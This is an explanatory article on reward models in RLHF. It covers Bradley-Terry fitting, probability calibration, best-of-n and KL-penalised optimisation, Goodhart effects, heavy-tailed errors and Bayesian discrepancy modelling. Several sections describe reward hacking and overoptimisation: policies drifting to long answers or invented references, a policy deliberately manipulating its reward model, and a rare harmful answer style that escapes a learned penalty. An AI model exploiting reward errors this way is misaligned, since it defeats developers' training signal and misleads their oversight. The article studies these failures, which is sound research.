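# Calibrating reward models as imperfect measures of human preferences

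## Reward models and what calibrating them can mean

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which should be higher when people would like the response better. AI developers fit it to people's comparisons of responses, then use it to train a language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use the score as a proxy for human judgement because people could not rate every response that a training run produces. A language model trained to raise the score may do so in ways that people would not approve of. Calibration refers to several ways of trying to keep the score, and developers' trust in it, in line with the human evidence it is based on.

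### Fitting scores to comparisons

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide RLHF into three stages. Engineers first fine-tune a language model, already trained to predict text, on good answers written by people. Next they sample pairs of responses, ask people which is better, and fit the reward model to the choices. Finally they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher on the reward model. At this stage researchers call the language model the policy, because it defines a probability distribution over responses.

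Comparisons are useful because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one, but they carry little information. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback, a user asked who the president of South Africa was. One system answered Jacob Zuma; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The user preferred the second answer, but the label does not record whether this was because of the name, the advice or the greater length, or how large the difference was.

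To turn such choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being chosen. If A scores 1.1 higher, its chance is 1 / (1 + 0.33), or 75%, and if it scores 2.2 higher, its chance is 90%. The formula also gives a score difference from observed choices. If 75 of 100 people choose A, the best-fitting difference is log(75/25), or 1.1. Training adjusts the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible. If the predicted chance for A is 75%, the pair adds −log 0.75 = 0.29 to the training loss when the labeller chooses A, and 1.39 when the labeller chooses B. The network is usually a language model whose final layer, which predicts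 the next word, is replaced with one that outputs a single number.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. If A scores 2.3 and B scores 1.2, adding 100 to both leaves the prediction at 75%. The added constant can also vary from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that two reward functions imply the same preferences whenever they differ by a function of the prompt alone. So a recipe that scores 5 is not necessarily a better answer than legal advice that scores 3. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes a further condition from classical theory, that scores are comparable only where comparisons connect the items, and says that for a neural network this means the training data must contain comparisons between similar responses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the formula as a local approximation to a complicated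 process, and recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on unseen pairs, its calibration and the behaviour of the system it trains.

### Two ways of optimising against the score

The simpler way needs no further training. In best-of-n sampling, the developer draws n responses from the initial policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Selection still changes which responses users see, and researchers measure the change by KL divergence: the average, over the new distribution, of the logarithm of a response's new probability divided by its old one. The standard formula is

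KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms, 16 samples give 1.84 and 1,000 samples give 5.91, so each further step away from the initial policy takes many more samples than the last. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound, and that it is nearly exact when the n samples are unlikely to contain repeats. In the paper's counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other, and its true divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69, even though the formula grows without limit as n increases. Long chatbot answers seldom repeat word for word, but for one-word answers the formula can badly overstate how far selection has moved from the initial policy.

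The second way is reinforcement learning, which changes the policy itself. If the score were the only goal, the best policy would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring response. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this collapse would happen even if the score captured human preferences perfectly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty and maximise

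average reward − β × KL(policy, initial policy)

where β sets the price of moving away. For a given prompt this objective has an exact optimum:

optimal policy(y) ∝ initial policy(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Korbak and colleagues interpret the optimal policy as a Bayesian update, with the initial policy as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. If two responses start out equally likely and their scores differ by 1.1, the higher-scoring one becomes three times as likely as the other when β = 1, and about 60,000 times as likely when β = 0.1.

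Adding a constant to every score for a prompt multiplies all these weights by the same factor, which cancels. It doesn't affect best-of-n sampling either, because that compares responses to only one prompt. Doubling the scores leaves every ranking intact, so accuracy and best-of-n choices stay the same, but it shifts the penalised optimum exactly as halving β would. An overconfident reward model, whose score differences are too large, therefore moves the policy further than its developers intended, and accuracy tests would not detect the problem.

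### Noise, scarce data and discrepancy

Labellers disagree with one another and with the people who employ them. Korbak and colleagues report that in early RLHF projects, annotators agreed with each other on 68% of comparisons in one project and 72% in another, and with the researchers on 77% and 63%. Collecting more labels averages out errors caused by carelessness, but when people want different things, it only measures the split more precisely. If people are divided 60 to 40 over a pair of responses, a single score for each response can only reflect their combined preferences.

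A second source of error is limited data, which leaves epistemic uncertainty. If the training set holds few comparisons of medical advice, many ways of scoring medical answers fit the data equally well. More labels fix this if they cover the responses in question. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found that reward model accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each doubling of the data brought a similar gain.

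Discrepancy is the systematic difference between the best-fitting model and the quantity it is meant to represent. It remains even with unlimited labels, because the model has the wrong form or because the labels measure something slightly different from the target. Xing (2026) models one such case in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*. There, a labeller's choice depends on the true difference in quality multiplied by the attention the labeller gives it, plus a default tendency such as a liking for a familiar format. An even split of labels between two responses can then mean that they are equally good, or that one is much better in a way that is hard to notice. The Bradley-Terry fit assigns a small difference in reward in both cases.

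Xing proves that uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose A is truly better than B, and B is better than C. People choose A over B 51% of the time and A over C 52% of the time, because A's merits are subtle, but they choose B over C 60% of the time, because C's fault is obvious. If each pair is compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks items by their total wins. For every 100 comparisons of each pair, B wins 49 + 60 = 109 and A wins 51 + 52 = 103, so the model ranks B first, and collecting more labels does not correct the error.

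There is some evidence that real votes depart from the formula. Xing found cyclic patterns in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. The patterns were larger than sampling noise would produce, and no single score per model can reproduce a cycle. Voters with different tastes or questions could also create cycles, so the result is stronger evidence against a single score than for attention as the cause. Xing also proves that choices alone cannot generally separate reward, attention and default tendencies.

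Preference labels also depend on the interface used to collect them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), people compared short routes of a vehicle that collects coins on its way to a goal. One can judge a route by the points it has gathered so far or by how good its decisions were, and the two standards can favour different routes. Training people in one standard, or showing them the relevant calculation, brought their choices close to it, although the points stayed the same. Rewording the question alone had a significant effect only in some settings. The two standards largely coincide for single chatbot replies, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about chatbot data. A larger dataset collected through the same interface would repeat the slant that the interface introduced.

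The harm done by a fixed discrepancy between a reward model and human preferences depends on which responses the policy produces. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) consider a reward model that cannot match human preferences on every response. Training it on unlimited pairs from the initial policy finds the best fit for that policy's responses, but a different fit would be better once the policy has changed. They therefore reweighted the existing comparisons towards responses that the current policy favours. For a summarisation model with a billion parameters, the win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% to 73.6%, as judged by a larger reward model rather than by people. The reweighting does not explain the whole gain, since about two-thirds of it appeared in a separate run that kept the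 old reward model and only measured the KL penalty from a more recent policy.

### Two meanings of calibration

In machine learning, calibration usually means probability calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a reward model is calibrated, people choose the favoured response in 75% of the pairs where the model gives it a 75% chance of being preferred. The usual measure is expected calibration error. To compute it, evaluators sort predictions into bins, find the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by bin size. Good calibration alone doesn't make a reward model useful, since a model that assigned 50% to every randomly ordered pair would have no calibration error but would not distinguish better responses from worse ones.

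Statisticians who work with computer simulations use "calibrate" in a different sense. They fit a model's parameters to observations while allowing that the model is wrong even at its best settings, and they often include an explicit term for the discrepancy. In RLHF, this means estimating both the reward model's score and where that score departs systematically from human judgement.

Bai and colleagues noticed that their crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. A reward model that predicted exactly how often they did so would have perfect probability calibration, but its predictions would still differ from the judgements the same people would make after clicking on the links.

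Their paper also contains an early check of probability calibration before reinforcement learning. They plotted the accuracy of their reward models, which they called preference models, against the difference between the two responses' scores, and compared the result with the Bradley-Terry curve. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the curve very closely. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident, meaning that people agreed with them a little more often than the scores implied. The data excluded pairs for which the labeller had expressed only the weakest preference.

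Bai and colleagues checked calibration because these scores would become the reward. If a score difference of 1.1 corresponds to a 75% preference, a policy that gains 1.1 points should win about three comparisons in four against its starting point, and developers can use the training curve to estimate how often people would prefer the new policy. Bai and colleagues said this inference holds only if the eventual users resemble the crowdworkers and the scores stay within the range that the calibration test covered.

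More recent reward models vary on this measure. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) tested models from RewardBench 2, a benchmark where reward models must pick the best of four responses. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. This relationship was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions, where one small error can ruin an otherwise good answer. The study did not train any policy against these models, so it does not show whether the better-calibrated ones would resist overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while human approval falls.

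### Held-out pairs and optimised responses

A calibration test averages over many pairs, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Thies and colleagues illustrate this with a weather forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain under two seasonal patterns. If it rains on 20% of days under one pattern and 40% under the other, the forecasts look perfect on average, although they are too high under the first pattern and too low under the second.

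The same can happen with a reward model. Suppose it predicts, for each pair in a large group, a 75% chance that people will prefer the response it favours. In 95% of the pairs, people agree with it 77% of the time. In the other 5%, the favoured response contains an invented reference, and people agree only 37% of the time. The average is 75%, so the model passes the test. Now suppose one in twenty responses from the initial policy contains an invented reference, and the reward model scores these responses above all others. Best-of-16 sampling will then return an invented reference whenever any of the 16 responses contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95^16, or 56%. With 100 samples the probability is over 99%. An error that barely affected the average now appears in most of the selected responses, even though the reward model hasn't changed.

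Bai and colleagues found that their own calibration weakened in this direction. Accuracy was 74% on test pairs from their earliest models, 70% on pairs from best-of-n selection and 67% on pairs from policies after reinforcement learning. Some of this drop is expected, since two good answers are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one. But crowdworkers' ratings of the trained policies also did not match the win rates predicted from the scores. They attributed this mismatch to a shortage of training data at high scores.

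LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested how artificial shifts in the input affect a reward model for English summaries. When they machine-translated the summaries into French, Spanish and German, accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.7%, and expected calibration error rose from 14.5% to 20.0%. Translating only the prompts reduced accuracy far less and slightly improved calibration. When they instead garbled the English summaries to varying degrees, overconfidence was worst under mild garbling; under heavy garbling, the model's confidence dropped as well and calibration recovered. Neither translation nor garbling resembles what a policy does to raise its score, but the result for mild garbling may still be relevant because a KL penalty keeps the policy fairly close to its starting point.

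Calibration sometimes persists under optimisation. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a judge's probability that an answer was correct as the reward, and compared that probability with an answer key throughout training. Over 100 steps and 25,600 answers from Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, the average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the true rate of correct answers. But 100 steps is a short run, and questions with an answer key are an easier target than human taste. For open-ended writing, the same kind of check requires new human comparisons of the trained policy's responses, which Bai and colleagues collected roughly weekly.

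## Why optimisation magnifies a reward model's errors

Optimisation magnifies random errors as well as systematic ones, such as the invented references described above. When a developer keeps the highest-scoring response, its score reflects both its quality and random error. The more responses the developer chooses from, the more this error tends to make the top score overstate the response's quality. The chosen response itself gets worse only if the errors take particular forms.

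### Independent noise

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, analyse a simple case in which the proxy reward is the true value X plus noise Z that is independent of it. Suppose both are normally distributed around zero, X with variance 1 and Z with variance 0.5, and the proxy reads 3. If the true value is x, the noise must be 3 − x, and the probability of that combination is proportional to

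exp(−x²/2) × exp(−(3 − x)²)

The first factor favours values of x near 0, because very good responses are rare. The second favours values near 3, because large noise is rare. The product peaks where x = 2(3 − x), which gives x = 2. As a function of x the product is a normal curve, so its peak is also its mean. The same steps with other variances give the general formula for a proxy reading p:

expected true value = p × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

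Here the factor is 1/1.5, or two-thirds. A reading of 3 implies a true value of 2, and the remaining point is noise.

With these variances, the best of 16 responses has an average score of 2.16 and an average true value of 1.44. For the best of 1,000, the averages are 3.97 and 2.65. The overstatement nearly doubles, but the true value also rises. It would still rise with more noise. Even if the noise had nine times the variance of the true values, each extra point of score would add a tenth of a point of true value on average. In Gao and colleagues' experiments with a simulated judge, the gold reward rose and then fell, so they concluded that something other than independent, well-behaved noise must be involved.

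### The optimiser's curse

The overstatement does not depend on normal distributions. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers an analyst who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would average out to the true value over many repetitions. Suppose there are three options, all worth zero, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the analyst overestimates the value of the chosen option by 0.85 on average. With 30 options, the highest estimate averages about 2.

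The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the option that is really best. The best option's estimate equals its true value on average, and that value is at least as high as the chosen option's true value. On average, therefore, the chosen option's estimate is at least as high as its true value, and it is higher whenever errors affect the choice.

The overestimate shrinks only slowly as the real differences between the options grow. If the three true values are one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time and still overestimates the chosen one by 0.54 on average. The 0.54 figure comes from a correction Smith and Winkler published in 2007; the original article gave 0.22.

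To correct this overstatement, Smith and Winkler start with a prior distribution over the true values, update it with the estimates, and choose the option with the highest posterior mean. The posterior mean is the average true value given the estimates, and the choice depends only on those estimates. So if the prior and the assumed noise are right, the expected overstatement is zero, however many options there are. The shrinkage formula above gives the posterior mean when the prior and the noise are both normally distributed.

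Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by two-thirds corrects the forecast but, like any rescaling, does not change which response ranks highest. The correction improves choices when some scores are noisier than others and it shrinks the noisier ones more. If true values have a variance of 1, a response that scores 4 with a noise variance of 3 has an expected true value of 1. A response that scores 3 with a noise variance of 0.5 has an expected true value of 2, so it is the better choice.

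All of this depends on the prior being right. Suppose a gambler wants the coin most likely to land heads. He knows that one coin lands heads 60% of the time. Another 100 coins are fair, but he doesn't know this and treats every possible bias as equally likely. He flips each of these 100 coins twice. Two heads raise a coin's posterior mean to 75%, and about 25 of the coins will show two heads. He almost always picks one of these, expecting 75% heads and getting 50%. Picking at random from all 101 coins would be slightly better, because he would sometimes get the 60% coin. A prior fitted to ordinary chatbot responses could be wrong about unusual ones in the same way, and every additional candidate adds another chance of choosing a response because its value was overestimated.

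### Four Goodhart effects

Best-of-n sampling and the exact KL-penalised optimum both select responses by score alone. For a given prompt, they change how often responses that score 3, for example, appear, but not how good those responses are on average. Whether optimisation helps therefore depends on how average true value changes with the score, including at scores the initial policy almost never reached.

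Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues use a 2018 classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, which divides the law into four types. Regressional Goodhart is selection for noise, as in the shrinkage formula. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches responses unlike the training data, where the usual relation between score and quality no longer holds. Causal Goodhart occurs when the reward model relies on a feature that correlates with quality but does not cause it. For example, informative answers may tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative. Adversarial Goodhart requires a policy that deliberately manipulates the reward model, and Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this.

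Gao and colleagues expected extremal effects to be the main reason for the fall in gold reward, and answer length shows how this can happen. Suppose the training data contains only answers of up to 200 words, in which each extra 100 words adds a point of quality, and the reward model applies the same rule at every length. Suppose also that real quality peaks at 300 words and then declines at the same rate. At 300 words, the score and the true value are both 3. At 600 words the score is 6 and the true value is 0, and at 900 words they are 9 and −3. A test on held-out answers of ordinary length would find no error. They report that in other experiments, optimised policies wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

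### Heavy-tailed errors

Even errors that are independent of quality can make the expected true value fall as the score rises, if very large errors are common enough. Suppose 99% of errors have a variance of 0.5, as before, but 1% are gross errors with a standard deviation of 10. A score of 3 still implies a true value of about 1.95. A score of 6 implies only 0.08, instead of 4 without the gross errors, because it is over 150 times as likely to come from a gross error on an ordinary response as from a smaller error on an excellent one.

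Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that selecting responses for ever higher reward-model scores can eventually lose all its benefit. They call an error distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the selected responses returns to that of the initial policy as the required score rises.

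A KL penalty does not rule out a large rise in score with little change in true value. Suppose the probability that the initial policy's score exceeds x is 1/x³. A new policy could produce scores above 1,000 once in every 100 responses and otherwise behave as before. This raises the average score by at least 10, at a KL divergence of only 0.15. If it instead produces scores above 100,000 once in every 10,000 responses, the average still rises by at least 10 and the divergence falls to 0.002. True value hardly changes in either case, because nearly all the responses are the same as before. With a light tail such as e^(−x), either change would require a divergence of about 10.

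Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist whenever the reward is heavy-tailed, but not that training finds them. They think the reward and the divergence would more likely grow together under a fixed penalty, which could allow true value to rise. They are more worried about setups that hold the divergence at a fixed target. Capping the reward removes the problem but can distort the goal where extreme outcomes matter. For instance, a trading system with capped rewards would have no reason to avoid enormous losses.

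They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores were roughly normal on 16,000 chatbot responses, but harder to classify on random text. They then searched for text that would maximise the larger model's score. A policy that used the best result 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35, the same as best-of-n sampling with about 1.7 million samples, but would gain less than 0.03 in average reward. This is evidence against heavy tails in this model, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and light-tailed scores do not strictly guarantee light-tailed errors.

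Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises true value without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit. This makes the fall that Gao and colleagues observed harder to explain. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that errors depend on quality, though they say the reward models in that study may have had heavier tails.

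A reward model's errors can do damage when they depend on true quality, even if they average zero at every level of quality. In one paper's counterexample, true values follow a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes errors only on responses with true values between −1 and 1. An extremely high score then almost always comes from a large error on one of these middling responses. As selection pushes scores higher, the true value of the selected responses approaches 1, not 0 as the paper states, because responses near the top of that range need slightly smaller errors to reach the same score. With either limit, further selection cannot raise quality beyond a fixed ceiling.

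### Low average error and bad policies

More training data reduces a reward model's average error. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, summarised in a 2025 post, Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues examine how far this helps. They measure a policy's regret from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst. They call a training distribution safe if every reward model with an average error below some limit ε leads to a policy with low regret.

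If the training distribution gives every possible response some probability, a small enough average error, ε, guarantees that regret stays within the limit the developer accepts. But the required ε is proportional to the probability of the rarest response. If that probability is one in a billion and the developer will accept a regret of 0.1, the guarantee requires an average error below about 7 × 10⁻¹¹, as a fraction of the reward's range. The paper also proves that no guarantee could relax this requirement by more than a factor of √2.

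For any realistic ε, they prove that a distribution is unsafe if some bad policy uses only responses that the training data almost never contains. The proof constructs a reward model that gives those responses very high scores and is correct on all others. In their example, a chatbot should refuse to explain how to build a bomb, and the reward model has learned to penalise helpful answers to such questions. Harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space are very rare in the data. If they make up one response in 10,000, the reward model can give them the top score and still have an average error of at most 0.0001. The policy that maximises the score will then always answer in that style.

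Collecting different data may only change which harmful styles the data covers poorly. Suppose there are more than 100 harmful styles that do not overlap. Their probabilities sum to at most 1, so at least one style must make up less than 1% of the data, which means that no training distribution is safe when ε is 0.01.

A version of the theorem also covers RLHF with a KL penalty, and the formula for the penalised optimum shows why the penalty is not enough. Suppose a harmful response has an initial probability of one in a billion and β is 0.1. If its score is about 2.1 higher than the others' (0.1 × log(10⁹)), it will make up half of the optimal policy's output. The response would most likely never appear in a million comparisons sampled from the initial policy, so no label would correct its score.

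These worst-case results show that a harmful reward model can have low training error, but they don't estimate how often training would produce one. Fluri and colleagues note that deep learning usually does better than its worst case, and they leave open how many practical failures come from such reward models.

### The gap between the proxy and gold optimum

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculate the loss exactly for a given error. They compare two policies under the same KL penalty, one optimised for the gold reward r* and the other for the proxy, and measure both by the gold reward. Let N be the residual, the proxy reward minus the gold reward. Their Proposition 3 gives the gap for a single prompt as

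gap = Cov(r*, w × (1 − e^(N/β) / E*[e^(N/β)]))

The covariance is over responses from the initial policy. The weight w is the factor by which optimising the gold reward multiplies a response's probability, and E* is an average over the gold-optimal policy. The fraction is the further factor by which the residual changes that probability. If the residual is the same for every response, the fraction equals 1 and the gap is zero. The gap therefore depends less on the size of the residual than on how it varies between responses.

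The KL coefficient β has a less simple effect. Take two equally likely responses, A with a gold reward of 1 and B with 0, and suppose the proxy is right about A but overrates B. The formula gives these gaps:

| β | B overrated by 0.5 | B overrated by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.012 | 0.037 |
| 1 | 0.109 | 0.354 |
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.993 |

Monteiro Paes and colleagues say that the error's impact grows exponentially as β falls, and they offer this as an explanation of overoptimisation. This fits the last column, where the proxy ranks B first and a weak penalty lets the policy move almost entirely to B. When the proxy overrates B by only 0.5, it still ranks A first, so a weak penalty brings both policies to A and the gap nearly closes. A proxy that exaggerates the difference between A and B can even make the gap negative, because its policy gets a higher gold reward than the gold-optimal policy,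 though with a larger KL divergence.

Their Proposition 4 limits the gap to a multiple of the root-mean-square residual on the initial policy's responses, so a small enough average error guarantees a small gap. However, the multiplier grows rapidly as β falls. For rewards between −1 and 1, the proof allows a multiplier of about 7 at β = 1 and about 5 billion at β = 0.1. This matches the lesson from Fluri and colleagues that a low average error offers little assurance under strong optimisation.

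Comparison data can also leave the residual undetermined. Suppose labellers compare answers that use web search only with each other, and answers from memory only with each other. Adding 10 to every score in the search group doesn't change the predictions for labelled pairs, so the Bradley-Terry loss stays the same. But the optimised policy may switch entirely to searching. Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that reward models need data on how strongly people prefer one response to another. Comparisons across the two groups would also help, because they would constrain the difference between the groups' scores.

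Proposition 3 describes policies that reach the exact optimum, but real training may not reach it. On a safety task, the theoretical maximum gain in reward was 2.76. Best-of-n sampling gained 2.72, while the best runs of GRPO and PPO, two common reinforcement learning algorithms, gained 2.12 and 2.08. The effect of an error may therefore depend on the path training takes.

### Harmless and helpful errors

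Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study that path for policy gradient methods, the family to which PPO and GRPO belong. In the simplest version of their model, each response has a logit, a number that determines its probability, and the logit grows at the rate

probability × (reward − current average reward)

Suppose an excellent response has a reward of 1 and an initial probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.8. The mediocre response's logit grows at a rate of 0.1 × 1.6 = 0.16, and the excellent one's at 0.01 × 1.8 = 0.018. Training therefore shifts probability mainly towards the mediocre response. Once that response dominates, the average reward is close to 0.8, and the excellent response's advantage over the average has shrunk from 1.8 to about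 0.2. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the mediocre response's logit falls slightly and training shifts probability directly to the excellent one.

Shang and colleagues call this a beneficial error. They prove that it can save an arbitrarily long time if the excellent response is rare enough at the start. The proof assumes a simplified policy, exact gradients and a single prompt. It also treats the responses as unrelated. If the mediocre response resembles the excellent one, moving towards the mediocre one may not cause a delay.

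An error is benign if it has little effect on training. Errors are usually benign when the response's score stays below the initial average, because training moves away from that response anyway, but they matter if it is the best response available. Errors on very improbable responses are also benign for a time. This is compatible with the result of Fluri and colleagues, who assume that the policy reaches its optimum, because Shang and colleagues follow the policy for a limited period. The probability below which their guarantee holds shrinks exponentially with training time.

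Harmful errors include the familiar case in which a bad response outscores the best one. They also include giving a middling score to a bad response that is more probable than the best one, because training can stall on the bad response even though the best one has the highest score. A similar stall occurred in experiments that trained a small language model to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting with a verb. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only full success could teach it both.

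These categories suggest a different way to test reward models. Ordinary accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally. Shang and colleagues instead ignored wrong rankings in which the worse response still scored below the policy's average. They trained four language models against each of 13 reward models and used another reward model to provide the gold rewards. The adjusted accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative, so even adjusted accuracy was a poor guide to which reward model would train the best policy.

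## Bayesian calibration with an explicit discrepancy term

To estimate a reward model's systematic errors, developers could borrow a statistical method that Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001) introduced in *Bayesian calibration of computer models* for simulations of physical systems. The method carries the uncertainty about a simulation's settings that remains after fitting it to measurements into the predictions, and adds a correction for the simulation's own errors. The usual practice at the time was to pick the settings that fitted the measurements and then predict as though the simulation were correct. Kennedy and O'Hagan illustrated their method with measurements from a release of radioactive material at Tomsk in Russia.

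### The model and its Gaussian process

For each measurement, the model is

observation = ρ × model(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise

Here x stands for conditions that scientists know, such as where they took the measurement. The calibration parameters θ are unknown and are the same for every measurement. In a simulation of airborne material, one of them might be the speed at which particles settle. The scale factor ρ is also unknown, and several later papers leave it out. The noise is measurement error. The discrepancy δ(x) is the gap between reality and the scaled simulation at its best settings, and it can vary with x.

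Because δ is an unknown function, a Bayesian analysis needs a prior distribution over functions, and Kennedy and O'Hagan used a Gaussian process. As Collins, Huerta and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations*, this means that the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. A Gaussian process has a mean, usually set to zero for a discrepancy, and a kernel, which gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. One common kernel gives a correlation of exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between the inputs in units of a chosen length scale. The correlation is 0.61 at a distance of 1, 0.14 at 2 and 0.01 at 3. An error observed at one input therefore changes the estimate at nearby inputs but has almost no effect on distant ones.

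The computation required for the exact calculation grows with the cube of the number of data points, so ten times as many require about a thousand times as much computation. Kennedy and O'Hagan used a second Gaussian process as a fast substitute for the simulation, which can take hours to run. A reward model scores a response quickly, so it would not need such a substitute.

### A machine with friction

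Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) used a simple example to show what goes wrong without δ. A machine turns effort x into work. The simulation predicts work of θx, where θ is the machine's efficiency without losses. The true θ is 0.65. The real machine loses some work to friction and produces 0.65x / (1 + x/20). At an effort of 4, for example, it does 2.17 units of work, while the simulation with the correct θ predicts 2.6.

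In a talk on this work, O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, gave the results of fitting θ with no discrepancy term. The table shows the posterior mean, with the standard deviation in brackets, for data from three ranges of effort:

| Measurements | Effort 0.1 to 2 | Effort 0.1 to 4 | Effort 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
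| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

In the middle column, the true value of 0.65 is three standard deviations from the estimate with 11 measurements and more than six with 91. In the last column, it is 17 away with 91 measurements. The 0.656 in the first column is close to the truth only by luck, since more data from the same range lower the estimate to 0.605. A straight line through the origin cannot represent friction, so the fit settles on a weighted average of the work per unit of effort. More data narrow the posterior around that average.

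Adding a zero-mean Gaussian process for δ makes the posterior for θ much wider, and extra data no longer make it misleadingly narrow, but it still misses the true value of 0.65. Predictions of the machine's output improve. With data on efforts up to 4, the combined model predicts the work at an effort of 1.5 well, and more measurements make that prediction better. Further measurements below 4 don't improve its prediction at an effort of 6.

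O'Hagan's other example is closer to overoptimisation, because it involves looking for a maximum. An object in a hot but cooling medium warms up and then cools down, and the simulation's curve has slightly the wrong shape. When the simulation was fitted without δ to 91 measurements from the first unit of time, it predicted a peak temperature of 19.4 (standard deviation 1.55) at time 5.0. The real peak was 12.2, at time 2.24, and by time 5 the true temperature had fallen to about 7.6, according to O'Hagan's formula. All the data came from the period when the temperature was still rising, and anyone who used the fitted curve to find the maximum would have gone well past it.

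### The same form for rewards

The model carries over to rewards if human utility takes the place of the physical system. What follows is an illustration and not a published method. For a given prompt, let the utility of response A be

u(A) = r(A) + δ(A)

where r is the reward model's score, which depends on its parameters θ. If people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model with these utilities, then

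P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid([r(A) − r(B)] + [δ(A) − δ(B)])

A preference therefore depends on the difference in scores plus the difference in discrepancies. In the earlier example of invented references, the reward model gave its favoured response a 75% chance of being preferred, which corresponds to a score difference of 1.1, but people agreed only 37% of the time. That frequency implies a utility difference of −0.53, so the discrepancies must differ by −1.63. If both responses contain an invented reference and the reward model overrates them equally, the discrepancies cancel and the comparison cannot reveal the error.

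These formulas omit the scale factor ρ because training can rescale a network's scores. If developers keep the network fixed, a value of ρ below 1 corrects an overconfident reward model, but only δ can correct a ranking. Setting ρ = 2/3 reproduces the shrinkage formula from the case of independent noise.

A Gaussian process prior on δ also makes predictions less confident. If δ has a variance of 1 at each response, the difference between two discrepancies has a variance of 2 × (1 − correlation), which is close to zero for nearly identical responses and 2 for unrelated ones. Without δ, a score difference of 2.2 implies a 90% preference. For unrelated responses, averaging over a discrepancy difference with mean 0 and variance 2 lowers this to 84%.

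The illustration leaves out a difficulty with using preference labels as observations. Kennedy and O'Hagan assume that measurements of the physical system are correct apart from random noise, but preference labels may also have systematic errors, such as the crowdworkers' liking for answers with broken web links. Estimating the gap to considered judgement requires labels from people who have opened the links.

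No published study appears to have applied Kennedy and O'Hagan's model to RLHF, so whether it would reduce overoptimisation is untested. Researchers have corrected reward scores in other ways, but those methods model the gap between reward scores and human preferences differently, so their results are not evidence for Kennedy and O'Hagan's model.

### Ratings near and far from the policy's responses

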